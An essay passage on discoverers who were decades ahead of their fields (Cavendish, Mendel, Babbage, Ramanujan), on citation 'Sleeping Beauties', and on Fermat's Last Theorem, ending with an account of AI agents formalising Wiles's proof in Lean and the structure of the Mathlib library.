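Lists of multiples also assume that the people in each entry discovered the same thing. The philosopher and historian Thomas Kuhn objected to this in a 1959 study of the conservation of energy. He examined twelve people who had each arrived at part of the idea by the mid-1850s, and found that they had mostly said different things, which only later physicists recognised as one principle. Ogburn and Thomas's list puts four of the twelve under a single heading. The same problem arises with Poincaré and Einstein, who published the same equations but disagreed about what moving clocks show.

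Darwin's and Wallace's theories were more alike than those of most people who made the same discovery independently, but the two men still disagreed on some points. Darwin thought that many animals owe their ornaments to the preferences of their mates, and Wallace came to doubt it. From 1869 Wallace also argued that natural selection could not have produced the human mind, which Darwin found hard to forgive.

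Merton could reply that two discoveries need not be identical if a field can build on either. Biologists could have started from Wallace's essay, just as logicians could have started from Church's work instead of Turing's. Merton also held that a genius does the work of a considerable number of lesser scientists, who together would eventually have made the same discoveries. On this view, replacing Darwin would have taken Wallace together with breeders, geologists and other naturalists, each supplying a part.

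This reply is reasonable, but it makes inevitability depend on how broadly one describes the discovery. Someone was very likely to show that species evolve. Natural selection would have been published by about 1858 even without Darwin, because Wallace had written his essay. But a theory with enough evidence to convert most naturalists to evolution by the mid-1870s depended far more on Darwin, who had spent twenty years collecting that evidence.

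## People who were decades ahead: Cavendish, Mendel, Babbage and Ramanujan

Poincaré was close behind Einstein in 1905, and Wallace caught up with Darwin before Darwin had published. But a few people had no rival for thirty years or more. Their cases are the best historical evidence of how far one person can get ahead of a field and how much the field gains from it.

### Cavendish's unpublished experiments

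Henry Cavendish (1731–1810) was a rich English aristocrat who worked mostly alone in his private laboratory. He experimented on electricity from 1771 to 1781 but published only two papers about it. *Editing Cavendish* (Falconer, 2015) traces what happened to the rest of his work, which he left in 20 packets of notes. Maxwell spent much of his last five years editing the notes and published them in October 1879, a month before he died. By then other people had rediscovered the main results.

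| Result | Cavendish | Next discoverer | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test showing that electric force falls with the square of the distance | by 1773 | Charles-Augustin de Coulomb, 1785 | 12 years |
| Glass, wax and other insulators each increase, by their own factor, the charge that two metal plates can store | by 1773 | Michael Faraday, 1837 | 64 years |
| The current through a conductor is proportional to the voltage | 1781 | Georg Ohm, 1827 | 46 years |

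Cavendish tested how electric force changes with distance, using a metal globe inside a hollow metal sphere. A narrow double cone drawn from a small charge anywhere inside a charged hollow sphere cuts out a patch of wall on each side. If one patch is three times as far away as the other, it has nine times the area and therefore nine times the charge. If force falls with the square of the distance, each bit of that charge pushes only a ninth as hard, so the two patches cancel. The same is true in every direction, so no charge should move inwards. Cavendish connected the globe to the sphere with a wire, electrified them, removed the wire and the sphere, and found no charge on the globe. He calculated that he would have noticed some if the power of the distance had differed from 2 by more than 1/50.

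Cavendish had the earlier results he needed for this. Newton had proved the matching theorem for gravity, and Benjamin Franklin had noticed that cork balls hung inside a charged cup were not drawn to its sides. Falconer (2016), in *No actual measurement … was required*, adds that Joseph Priestley had pointed out the analogy between the two. Cavendish was the first to combine these results in a precise test.

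Cavendish's work on currents was a leap. Measurements like his usually required a steady source of current, which Alessandro Volta's battery provided in 1800, and a galvanometer, an instrument for measuring current that dates from 1820. Cavendish used stored charge and his own body instead. He discharged one jar through himself and a tube of salt water, then a second jar through himself and another tube, and adjusted the length of one column of water until both shocks felt equally strong. In four series of trials, he found that the force needed to drive a current grows as the current raised to the power 1.08, 1.03, 0.976 and 1.00. Under Ohm's law, the power is exactly 1. Maxwell was so taken with the method that he had an American astronomer, who had come to discuss astronomy, put his hands in basins of water and receive shocks.

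Physicists gained very little from Cavendish's lead while it lasted. They accepted his figures for how well sea water conducts, which he had published without explaining how he got them, but Coulomb, Faraday and Ohm had to start from scratch. Maxwell thought that if Cavendish had published, "the science of electrical measurement would have been developed much earlier". That may have been too optimistic, because Falconer notes that electricians generally neglected even the work Cavendish did publish.

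The notes still had some use a century later. Maxwell and a student repeated the globe experiment and showed that the exponent of the distance differs from 2 by at most 1/21,600. Maxwell also used Cavendish's measurements on insulators to support his own theory.

### Mendel's peas

Gregor Mendel was a monk and teacher in Brno, now in the Czech Republic. In an 1866 paper he reported the results of crossing pea plants that differed in one trait. When he crossed round-seeded plants with wrinkled-seeded ones, he got only round seeds. When he let the hybrids fertilise themselves, he counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1.

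In modern terms, each plant has two copies of a gene and passes on one of them at random. A quarter of the hybrids' offspring therefore receive two "round" copies, half receive one of each, and a quarter receive two "wrinkled" copies. One "round" copy is enough to make a seed round, so the ratio of round to wrinkled seeds is 3 to 1. A third of the round seeds should also grow into plants that produce only round seeds. Mendel grew 565 plants from round seeds, and 193 of them (34%) produced only round seeds.

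Mendel's 1866 result did not require a leap beyond existing knowledge. Seed dealers sold varieties that bred true, botanists had been crossing plants for a century, and the mathematics was elementary. He had no statistical test of how well counts fit a ratio, since Karl Pearson published the standard one in 1900, but his counts were large enough that he did not need one. Even so, 34 years passed before Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich Tschermak reported similar experiments and drew attention to his paper.

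Historians disagree about how completely botanists ignored Mendel. According to the article *Johann Gregor Mendel*, several publications mentioned his paper before 1900, but nobody grasped its main point. One of these publications was a standard handbook on plant hybrids from 1881. *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* lists competing explanations for the neglect: Darwin's theory may have taken up everyone's attention, few people may have seen the journal, or Mendel may have harmed his own case by giving up research after he became abbot. After his work on peas, Mendel had also crossed hawkweeds, which did not follow the same pattern. Botanists later learned that hawkweeds often make seeds without fertilisation.

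Historians also dispute whether Mendel had discovered what his readers in 1900 thought he had. Robert Olby argued in *Mendel No Mendelian?* (1979) that Mendel was asking whether crosses can produce new species, and had no clear idea of paired genes. Mendel wrote the offspring of a hybrid as *A* + 2*Aa* + *a*, whereas a geneticist would write *AA* + 2*Aa* + *aa*. *Bicentennial of Gregor Johann Mendel’s birth* likewise says that his letters stood for visible characters, and that the three botanists, not Mendel, formulated "Mendel's laws".

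But Mendel did explain the ratios, by supposing that hybrids make equal numbers of egg and pollen cells of each pure type. This is the core of the later theory. Correns, who had every reason to want the credit, wrote that Mendel had given the same explanation "as far as that was possible in 1866". The question may never be settled, because Mendel's notebooks were burned long before anyone understood his paper (van Dijk, Weissing and Ellis, 2018, *How Mendel's Interest in Inheritance Grew out of Plant Improvement*).

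Mendel's work gave geneticists a founding text but probably saved them little time. De Vries and Correns had done their own crosses, so the results would have appeared in 1900 anyway. Their work may not have been fully independent of Mendel's, though. Correns had come across Mendel's paper in 1896, and some historians doubt de Vries's account of when he read it.

### Stent's idea of premature discovery

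In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery*, the molecular biologist Gunther Stent (1972) proposed prematurity as a general explanation for such delays. He called a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps could connect its implications to what scientists generally accept. In 1866, nobody could connect hereditary units to anything known about the body. By 1900, biologists had watched chromosomes divide under the microscope and had become used to statistics. On this account, Mendel could make his discovery without these later developments, but his readers needed them to connect it to what they knew.

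Stent's main example was Oswald Avery's 1944 discovery. Avery and his colleagues used an extract from a dangerous strain of pneumonia bacteria to turn a harmless strain into a dangerous one. The change was hereditary, and they showed that the active substance was DNA. Geneticists knew of this work but did little with it. Chemists thought DNA repeated the same four units in a fixed order, and such a molecule could no more carry information than starch could. When 20 eminent geneticists wrote essays surveying their subject in 1950, only one discussed Avery's result at any length.

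By then Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of DNA's four units differ between species. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that when a virus infects a bacterium, at least 80% of its DNA enters and at least 80% of its protein stays outside. Geneticists accepted almost at once that genes consist of DNA, because they could now see how DNA might carry genetic information. Better evidence cannot explain the change in opinion, since the new experiment was, if anything, less chemically precise than Avery's.

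A discovery is easy to call premature once everyone has accepted it, so Stent offered a case from his own time. Some psychologists claimed they could transfer a memory from a trained animal to an untrained one by injecting tissue extracts. Few brain researchers bothered to check, and Stent thought this was reasonable, because even a true result would have connected with nothing they knew. The chemist Michael Polanyi took the same view of his own case. His theory of how gases stick to solids, published from 1914 to 1916, met such ridicule that he thought defending it further would have ended his career. Others rediscovered it only in the 1950s. He still held that scientists must presume evidence against the accepted view to be wrong, or they would waste time on errors.

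Avery's case also shows a weakness in Stent's idea. Chargaff later said he had turned to DNA because of Avery's paper, so a discovery that most of the field could not use led one reader to supply the missing connection. If everyone had ignored the paper, as Stent's argument would allow, the delay might have been much longer than eight years.

Cavendish's results don't meet Stent's definition, at least for the law of force. His contemporaries could have understood that experiment, but they never heard of it.

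### Babbage's engines

In the early 1820s, the English mathematician Charles Babbage began designing a machine to calculate mathematical tables, which were full of mistakes when people calculated them by hand. His Difference Engine needed only to add. For example, the formula *x*² + *x* + 41 gives 41, 43, 47, 53 and 61 for *x* from 0 to 4. The gaps between these values are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and each gap is 2 more than the one before. A machine that starts with 41, 2 and 2 can therefore produce the whole table by repeated addition, and a similar method works for every polynomial.

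In 1834 Babbage began designing a far more ambitious machine, a general-purpose computer called the Analytical Engine. It would have a "store" for numbers and a separate "mill" to do arithmetic on them. Punched cards would specify the operations, and the machine could repeat steps or choose between them depending on earlier results. Ada Lovelace published a detailed account of it in 1843, including a program to calculate the Bernoulli numbers.

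Babbage had gear wheels, the mathematics of differences and the punched cards that Joseph Marie Jacquard had used to control looms. He came up with the idea of one machine that could carry out any calculation. Others could have built on that idea separately, so it counts as a missing prerequisite that he supplied. Nobody published a comparable design until Percy Ludgate, an Irish accountant, did in 1909. Konrad Zuse had a working program-controlled computer in Berlin in 1941, 107 years after Babbage began.

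Babbage finished neither engine. The British government spent about £17,500 on the Difference Engine and gave up in 1842 with only a section of it assembled. Cost, Babbage's quarrel with his chief engineer and his habit of starting on a better design seem to have mattered at least as much as the usual explanation, which is that British workshops could not make thousands of precise, nearly identical parts. In 1991 the Science Museum in London completed the calculating section of a later version, which has about 4,000 parts, to a precision that Victorian engineers could have achieved, and it worked. A Swedish father and son, Georg and Edvard Scheutz, had built a simpler difference engine in the 1840s and 1850s after reading about Babbage's. The Analytical Engine would have been far larger, and nobody has built it, so it may have been beyond the industry of the time.

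Unlike Cavendish, Babbage published and lobbied, and some of his contemporaries understood him. But nobody could run his design, which made it hard to build on, and the people who built the first computers took little from him. Zuse learned of Babbage only later. Howard Aiken, who designed the Harvard Mark I of 1944, admired him, but Aiken's machine could not at first choose its next step based on earlier results, a feature Babbage had already planned. By then, engineers could use electrical switches instead of making so many precise gears.

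### Ramanujan's formulas

Srinivasa Ramanujan grew up in a poor family in southern India. At about 16 he borrowed George Carr's *Synopsis*. The book listed some 5,000 mathematical results, most with little or no proof and few from later than the 1860s. He worked largely from it for the next ten years. In January 1913 he sent about 120 results to G. H. Hardy, a leading mathematician in Cambridge, who soon concluded that Ramanujan was a genius and arranged for him to come to England.

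Some of Ramanujan's results were already known, some were wrong, and others were new and astonished Hardy, who later described him as "pitting his brains against the accumulated wisdom of Europe". Hardy guessed that about two thirds of what Ramanujan found in India was rediscovery. Bruce Berndt, who went through the more than 3,000 entries in the notebooks and published proofs from 1985 on, thought at least two thirds of them were new. Berndt's estimate deserves more weight because he checked the entries one by one.

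Ramanujan's work on prime numbers shows how a missing prerequisite can lead to mistakes. He believed he had an extremely accurate formula for how many primes lie below any given number. It worked well for small numbers but failed for large ones. Bernhard Riemann had shown in 1859 that the irregularities in the primes depend on a function of complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. Carr's book did not teach that theory, and Ramanujan had not found a way to do without it.

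His best-known result needed both kinds of knowledge. A partition of a number is a way to write it as a sum of whole numbers, so 4 has five partitions (4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1). In 1918 Hardy and Ramanujan showed that for large *n* the number of partitions is close to

*e*^(π√(2*n*/3)) / (4*n*√3).

Hardy and Ramanujan's simpler formula gives about 199 million partitions of 100, and the true number is 190,569,292. A fuller version gave 3,972,999,029,388.004 for the partitions of 200, which is only 0.004 too high. Ramanujan supplied much of the insight into the formula's form, and Hardy supplied the complex analysis to prove it. James Uspensky found the simpler formula independently two years later.

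Most of Ramanujan's new formulas used methods that European mathematicians had possessed for decades. Like Mendel, he was the first to combine what was available, though in a quantity nobody else has matched. He leapt ahead of his field in January 1920, three months before he died, when he described to Hardy 17 examples of what he called mock theta functions, without properly defining them. Mathematicians proved many facts about the examples but could not say what they had in common until 2002, when Sander Zwegers explained it using theory that did not exist in 1920. Ramanujan had reached them by another route. Unlike the other three, he also influenced his field quickly, because Hardy could recognise his results, prove many of them and publish them.

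### Papers that nobody cites for decades

Famous cases cannot show how common late recognition is. In 2004 Anthony van Raan gave the name "Sleeping Beauty" to a paper that goes unnoticed for a long time and then suddenly attracts attention. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for such papers among 22.4 million that had at least one citation. They plotted each paper's citations per year and drew a straight line from the year of publication to the peak. Their "beauty coefficient" adds up how far the real curve falls below this line:

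*B* = sum of (*ℓ*ₜ − *c*ₜ) / max(1, *c*ₜ), for every year *t* up to the peak,

where *c*ₜ is the number of citations in year *t* and *ℓ*ₜ is the height of the line. Suppose a paper has no citations for nine years after the year it appears and 50 in the tenth. The line rises by 5 a year, so *B* is 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 9), or 225. If the paper had received 5 citations in each of those nine years, *B* would be only 36. Either score is enough for the top 1%, and the top thousand papers all have at least 318.

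Ke and colleagues found a continuous range from ordinary papers to Sleeping Beauties. Chance does not explain the high scores. When they shuffled the citations among physics papers while keeping the order in time, no paper scored above 30. With the actual citations, a 1951 physics paper scored 1,722. Work by famous scientists can also be neglected. A 1935 paper by Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete ranks fourteenth in all of science, with an awakening in 1994. This supports Stent, who rejected the idea that Mendel's and Avery's work was neglected because the two men were obscure or modest.

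The attention often comes from another field. For about 80% of the top thousand papers, at least three quarters of the citations come from outside their own discipline. The second-highest score belongs to a 1958 recipe for graphite oxide, which researchers began citing heavily in 2007, after physicists isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The chemists who developed the recipe had supplied a prerequisite for work that nobody had yet thought of, so it would be odd to say that they were 49 years ahead in understanding anything.

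Low citation counts also do not prove that a paper was neglected. The top paper, by Herbert Freundlich (1906), describes how dissolved substances stick to surfaces, and chemists used his equation for most of the century without citing him. Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, a way to summarise data with many variables, "awoke" in 2002, but statisticians had used the method since the 1930s.

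Later studies add that recognition depends on who is reading. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) scored 852,919 papers twice, once from citations in other papers and once from citations in patents. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.09, so scientists and inventors overlook different papers. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) applied the measure to pairs of papers and identified 1,196 pairs that authors began to cite together only after a long delay. In some of these pairs, both results may have been available for years before anyone saw that they were related. Eugene Garfield, who founded the main citation index, wrote a 1980 article on late recognition that itself drew little notice for 26 years, according to *Forsaking your own* (2025).

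### The leads nobody knows about

Historians can tell that a discoverer was ahead of the field only if the discoverer wrote the result down, the record survived, other people later reached the same result, and someone noticed the match.

Cavendish's papers were nearly lost. He left them to relatives, who eventually lent them to the electrician William Snow Harris. After Harris died in 1867, Maxwell took years to find out that Harris's son had them, and then needed the Duke of Devonshire's help to get them back. Some of Ramanujan's last work, including much on mock theta functions, came even closer to being lost. In 1965 a mathematician found it in a foot-deep heap of a dead colleague's papers that were to be burned within days. Nobody knows how often unpublished papers survive, but if they had an even chance of surviving each 50 years, three quarters would be gone after a century, and for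 every Cavendish on record there would be three whom nobody has heard of.

Printed work survives better but can still go unread. Ke and colleagues' database contained 35.2 million papers, of which they left out the 12.8 million that were uncited. Many of these were recent and most were probably unimportant, but any discovery that nobody has yet noticed would be among them. It may remain unnoticed. In a 2004 study, summarised in his *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), van Raan found that the chance of an awakening falls steeply the longer a paper has gone almost uncited.

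Given these losses, people have probably got far ahead of their fields more often than the record shows. The record also makes people who broke with their field look more reliable than they were, because historians have little reason to remember the many who were wrong. Anyone who met Mendel in 1866 would have had to tell him apart from those others without knowing who would turn out to be right.

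We can also measure the length of a lead only after others catch up. Archimedes found volumes by imagining solids cut into thin slices, in a work that scholars recovered in 1906 from under the text of a medieval prayer book. By then mathematicians had developed the same idea into calculus, so they recognised at once what he had done. If the work had turned up in 1500, readers would have had much less to compare it with. A correct result from 1800 that science will not reach until 2100 would look mistaken or unremarkable today.

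## Fermat's Last Theorem and machine-written proofs

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. The French lawyer Pierre de Fermat wrote this claim in the margin of a book around 1637, and added that he had a marvellous proof that the margin was too narrow to contain. Andrew Wiles published the first known proof in 1995. If Fermat had a proof, he was about 358 years ahead of everyone else, a far longer lead than Mendel's or Babbage's.

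Mathematics is a good place to study how results depend on one another, because each step in a proof has to follow from earlier results. Mathematicians have also begun to write proofs that computers can check, and programs can extract a complete dependency diagram from these proofs.

The theorem only needs to be proved for *n* = 4 and the odd primes, because every exponent above 2 is a multiple of one of these. A solution for *n* = 15, for example, would also give one for *n* = 3, since *a*¹⁵ = (*a*⁵)³. Fermat himself proved the case *n* = 4 and Leonhard Euler dealt with *n* = 3, which left the primes from 5 upwards. In the 1840s Ernst Kummer proved the theorem for all "regular" primes, which include every odd prime below 100 except 37, 59 and 67, but his method could not cover the remaining primes.

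### A curve that cannot exist

Wiles's proof is a proof by contradiction. It starts from a supposed counterexample, *a*ᵖ + *b*ᵖ = *c*ᵖ for some prime *p*. In the mid-1980s the German mathematician Gerhard Frey used such a counterexample to write down the equation

*y*² = *x*(*x* − *a*ᵖ)(*x* + *b*ᵖ).

This is an elliptic curve, which means roughly that *y*² equals a cubic expression in *x* with three different roots. The roots here are 0, *a*ᵖ and −*b*ᵖ. The distances between them are *a*ᵖ, *b*ᵖ and *a*ᵖ + *b*ᵖ, which equals *c*ᵖ. All three are therefore perfect *p*th powers, which is very unusual. Frey suspected that such a curve could not be modular.

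A small example shows what "modular" means. Take the curve *y*² + *y* = *x*³ − *x*² and count its solutions in remainders. If *x* and *y* can only be 0 or 1 and we keep only remainders after division by 2, all four pairs are solutions. With remainders after division by 3, four of the nine pairs are solutions, and with 5, four of the 25. Subtracting each count from its prime gives 2 − 4 = −2, 3 − 4 = −1 and 5 − 4 = 1. Now multiply out this infinite product:

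*q* × (1 − *q*)²(1 − *q*²)²(1 − *q*³)²… × (1 − *q*¹¹)²(1 − *q*²²)²… = *q* − 2*q*² − *q*³ + 2*q*⁴ + *q*⁵ + …

The coefficients of *q*², *q*³ and *q*⁵ are −2, −1 and 1, the same three numbers, and the match continues for every prime. The series is a modular form, which is a highly symmetric function. A curve is modular if the coefficients of some modular form match all its counts in this way. Each form has a whole number called its level, which is 11 here. In the 1950s Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura began to suspect that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular, although nothing in the definition of the curves suggests it.

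Jean-Pierre Serre worked out exactly what was missing from Frey's argument, and Kenneth Ribet proved it in 1986. Points on an elliptic curve can be added together, and there are *p*² points for which adding *p* copies of the point gives zero. The coordinates of these *p*² points are usually irrational, and algebraic symmetries, such as the one that exchanges √2 and −√2, shuffle the points in a pattern. Two curves or forms can share this "mod *p*" pattern even if they differ in other ways.

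If Frey's curve were modular, the level of its form would be the product of all the primes that divide *abc*. But because the distances between the roots are *p*th powers, the mod *p* pattern does not require the odd primes to be in the level. Ribet showed that one could then remove them one at a time, each time finding another form with the same pattern. If the primes were 2, 3, 5 and 7, for example, the level would fall from 210 to 2. But the lowest level that has any forms of the required kind is 11, so Frey's curve cannot be modular. This argument works only if the mod *p* pattern does not break up into simpler ones, which theorems Barry Mazur proved in the 1970s guarantee.

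### Why the curve would have to be modular

Ribet had shown that if all elliptic curves are modular, Fermat's Last Theorem is true. Wiles heard about this in 1986 and spent most of the next seven years working on modularity, largely in secret. He only needed to prove modularity for "semistable" curves, a class that includes Frey's.

Wiles started with the prime 3. The mod 3 pattern involves nine points and at most 48 ways to shuffle them. Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell had proved around 1980 that such a small pattern comes from a modular form, provided it does not break up. But a match modulo 3 is weak evidence about the curve, since −2, 1 and 4 all leave the same remainder when divided by 3. Wiles needed the match to hold modulo 9, 27, 81 and every higher power of 3, because then the numbers themselves must be equal.

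Mazur had developed a theory of such extensions in the 1980s. His deformation theory collects all the suitable ways to extend a mod 3 pattern to higher powers of 3 in a single algebraic object, *R*. A second object, *T*, collects the extensions that come from modular forms. Every extension in *T* is also in *R*, so Wiles had to show that *R* contains no others, which is written *R* = *T*. The elliptic curve supplies one of the extensions in *R*, so this would prove that the curve is modular.

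The remaining case was the one where the mod 3 pattern does break up. In May 1993 Wiles found that he could handle it by using a second elliptic curve with the same mod 5 pattern as the first and a usable mod 3 pattern. The second curve is modular by the argument above, so their shared mod 5 pattern comes from a modular form, and he could repeat the argument for the first curve with 5 in place of 3.

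The remaining case was curves whose mod 3 pattern breaks up. For each such curve, Wiles found a second elliptic curve with the same mod 5 pattern and a usable mod 3 pattern. The second curve is modular by the argument above, so the mod 5 pattern they share comes from a modular form. He could then repeat the argument for the first curve with 5 in place of 3.

| Part of the proof | Who supplied it | Published |
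|---|---|---|
| The curve's mod *p* pattern does not break up | Mazur | 1977–78 |
| The mod 3 pattern comes from a modular form | Langlands, Tunnell | 1980–81 |
| The curve made from a counterexample | Frey | 1986 |
| The level can be lowered to 2 | Serre (the conjecture), Ribet (the proof) | 1987, 1990 |
| Deformation theory | Mazur | 1989 |
| *R* = *T*, and the switch from 3 to 5 | Wiles, Taylor | 1995 |

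Wiles did more than combine available results. The proof that *R* = *T* was a missing prerequisite, and by 2001 other mathematicians had used its method separately to show that all elliptic curves with rational coefficients are modular. His proof was therefore a leap, but five of the six parts were other people's work, mostly from the two decades before 1995.

Ribet finished his part of the proof years before anyone knew whether semistable curves were modular. Mathematicians can prove that B follows from A while A is still a conjecture, whereas a chemist cannot take a reading from a thermometer that nobody has built. Logical dependence therefore restricts mathematicians less than it seems to. The argument for B needs A to be true, but mathematicians can prove A before or after they prove that A implies B, as long as someone has conjectured A.

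### Could Fermat have had a proof?

Fermat's contemporaries could not have found this proof because they had no theory of functions of complex numbers, no modular forms and no method for describing the symmetries of an equation's roots, which Évariste Galois developed around 1830. Fermat later posed the cases of cubes and fourth powers as challenges but never mentioned the general claim again, so he had probably noticed a mistake in his own proof.

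None of this rules out a different proof. According to the *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint*, several proofs now exist, but all take broadly the same approach, using elliptic curves and modular forms. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, an announcement by the AI company Anthropic, mentions a prize offered in 1908 that drew 621 incorrect attempts in its first year. Centuries of failure are fair evidence that no short elementary proof exists, but they cannot establish it, because people who share training tend to try the same ideas, and few professionals look for another proof once a theorem has one.

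An unproved inequality gives an idea of how short another route might be. Suppose that whenever *A* + *B* = *C* and the three numbers have no common factor, *C* is less than the square of the product of the different primes dividing *ABC*. This is a strong version of the *abc* conjecture of 1985. Apply it to *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ. The primes that divide *a*ⁿ*b*ⁿ*c*ⁿ are the same ones that divide *abc*, so their product is at most *abc*, which is less than *c*³. The inequality then gives

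*c*ⁿ < (*c*³)² = *c*⁶,

so *n* is at most 5, and mathematicians had proofs for 3, 4 and 5 by the 1820s. Anyone in Fermat's circle could have followed this derivation. The inequality itself has no generally accepted proof, and it may well need more machinery than Wiles used. Still, the example shows that an alternative route could have just one difficult prerequisite.

### The proof in Lean

Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical proofs. A small program at its core, the kernel, checks that every step follows from earlier ones and ultimately from a few axioms. Papers for human readers skip obvious steps and cite other papers, but in Lean the skipped steps and cited results must be proved too. Most proofs therefore start from Mathlib, a library of proved results that volunteers have built over years.

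Since 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The project's page, *Fermat's Last Theorem*, describes a modern variant of Wiles's argument, planned by Taylor, and lists funding until September 2029. According to *A Blueprint for Fermat's Last Theorem*, Mathlib contains most of an undergraduate degree and parts of several master's courses, and the task resembles teaching a computer a graduate course. The funded phase aims to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s, not to prove it in full. In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard reports that he had completed this reduction on paper except for one theorem, similar to Wiles's *R* = *T*, which he planned to prove in lectures in 2026.

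Anthropic finished first, with a complete proof written by dozens of copies of its AI model Claude from 7 to 17 August 2026, following a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives the proof's size as 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 minor lemmas and 13 million lines of code, more than five times as long as Mathlib. People wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasional instructions about priorities. The model produced about six billion tokens (word fragments). The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* puts the cost at $300,000, using the list price of a comparable model, compared with a five-year grant of £1 million for Buzzard's project.

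Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the overall state of the work. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps all the statements in a dependency graph. The Next Web treats the platform as the only thing that changed, but Anthropic also mentions a new multi-agent system.

Each node of the graph was a statement with links to the statements it relied on. An agent could prove a statement by assuming the ones it relied on, even if nobody had proved them yet, so the agents did not have to follow the order of Wiles's argument. On the first day they proved that the extra primes from Taylor and Wiles's repair exist, but they did not finish the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, where the argument for modularity starts, until the eleventh. At 10 p.m. that day an agent proved the last open statement. Within a minute the platform had marked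 *R* = *T*, Ribet's theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, because all three depended on it.

This way of working depends on having the right statements, and the agents sometimes got them wrong. One lemma was expected to take a few days until an agent noticed that the suggested proof used Ribet's theorem, which the project had expected to take months. On the last day, an agent found a counterexample to a lemma that had passed review, before anyone had tried to prove it. Other estimates were too long. On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, but the agents finished it that evening.

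Claude's proof depended on the work of earlier mathematicians. Buzzard, in a passage quoted on Hacker News, says that Claude's version of Wiles's argument covers only primes from 17 upwards. For smaller primes, the proof uses an earlier human formalisation of Kummer's result, from the 1840s, that the theorem holds for regular primes. It also adapts 106 files from earlier formalisation projects. But Mathlib lacked many of the objects that Wiles took for granted, so the agents had to construct them in Lean themselves.

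The figure of 29,511 theorems overstates how much they built. In a later assessment published by Anthropic, Claude estimated that about two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Hardly any of the mathematics is new. The Next Web quotes Buzzard as saying that the proof "just faithfully follows the early literature on the proof and adds nothing".

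### Whether the check can be trusted

Few people doubt Wiles's proof, and Buzzard puts the probability that it is correct at 99.9%. With a machine-written proof of 13 million lines, a different worry is that the checker might accept it because of a bug. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a few lines of Lean that appear to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that they use a mismatch in a Lean function that cuts pieces out of text. In a certain extreme case, the function's logical definition gives an empty piece, but its compiled version gives the whole text. Together these results imply that an empty text is not empty, and any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, follows from that contradiction.

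The fake proof relied on a command that tells Lean to trust compiled code, not on a fault in the kernel. This command shows up as an extra axiom. Claude's proof uses only the three axioms that Mathlib relies on, so it cannot contain this trick. A second, independently written kernel also accepted Claude's proof. Buzzard compiled the code himself and found nothing suspicious in the roughly 100 lines that were neither definitions nor proofs. These checks make a hidden flaw very unlikely, although two kernels could in principle share a mistake.

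Mathematicians cannot easily use the proof yet. It covers Mazur's, Ribet's and the other major theorems only in the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem requires. Mathlib needs general theorems in readable files, and its reviewers already have around 3,000 open submissions. Buzzard's group is still adding number theory to Mathlib and writing a guide for exploring the modern proof. In *FLT*, a post on his blog Xena, Buzzard congratulated Anthropic on completing a well-known list of 100 theorems to formalise, of which Fermat's was the last.

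### What formal libraries look like

Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead tried to derive mathematics from explicit axioms by hand in *Principia Mathematica*. In *Formal vs self-organised knowledge systems*, Masucci (2011) turned its first volume, from 1910, into a network of 2,125 statements, with 6,805 links connecting statements to the ones they help prove. A few statements are used throughout the book, but most are used only near where they appear. The number of statements with *k* uses falls roughly as *k* to the power −2.5, so statements with 10 uses are nearly six times as common as statements with 20. Citations between papers in the journal *Scientometrics* follow a similar pattern. One explanation is that authors in both logic and ordinary research find well-used results easier to remember and use again.

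Mathlib is far larger. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, counted 308,129 definitions and theorems and 8.4 million links between them in February 2026. The most heavily used items are not famous theorems. The second most used, with 69,580 uses, is the principle that everything equals itself, and the Chinese remainder theorem, a staple of number theory courses, is not in the top 100. These counts are a poor guide to importance because Lean inserts 74% of the links automatically. For example, when an author writes *a* + 0 = *a*, Lean records links to the definitions of addition and zero even though the author never mentions them.

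The longest chain in the library has only 84 steps. If we sort the items into levels by the length of the longest chain leading to each, there are at most 85 levels, so at least one level has more than 3,600 items that do not depend on each other. Mathematics in this form is much wider than it is deep. A large enough team that knew every statement beforehand could write the library one level at a time, in about 85 rounds.

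Mathematicians could not necessarily have discovered it all in 85 rounds, because discoverers do not know the statements beforehand and library authors remove the detours that led to a result. The number is also uncertain. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, measured chains of about 300 steps in an October 2025 version of Mathlib. Their count included some items that Lean generates internally, which may explain part of the difference.

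Li and colleagues also distinguished between links that come from statements and links that come from proofs. In 44% of cases, one item depends on another only because the first item's proof uses the second. Another proof might not need it, so a large share of the dependencies in Mathlib come from the chosen proofs and not necessarily from the theorems themselves. Nobody has measured how many of these links every possible proof would need, and there is no general method for doing so.

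Aksenov and colleagues asked how long Mathlib's entries would be without any intermediate definitions or theorems. They repeatedly replaced every reference with its full contents until only Lean's most basic terms were left. The expanded length roughly doubles with each level of depth. One entry in algebraic geometry would need about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But the typical entry as written has only 50 to 120 symbols at every depth.

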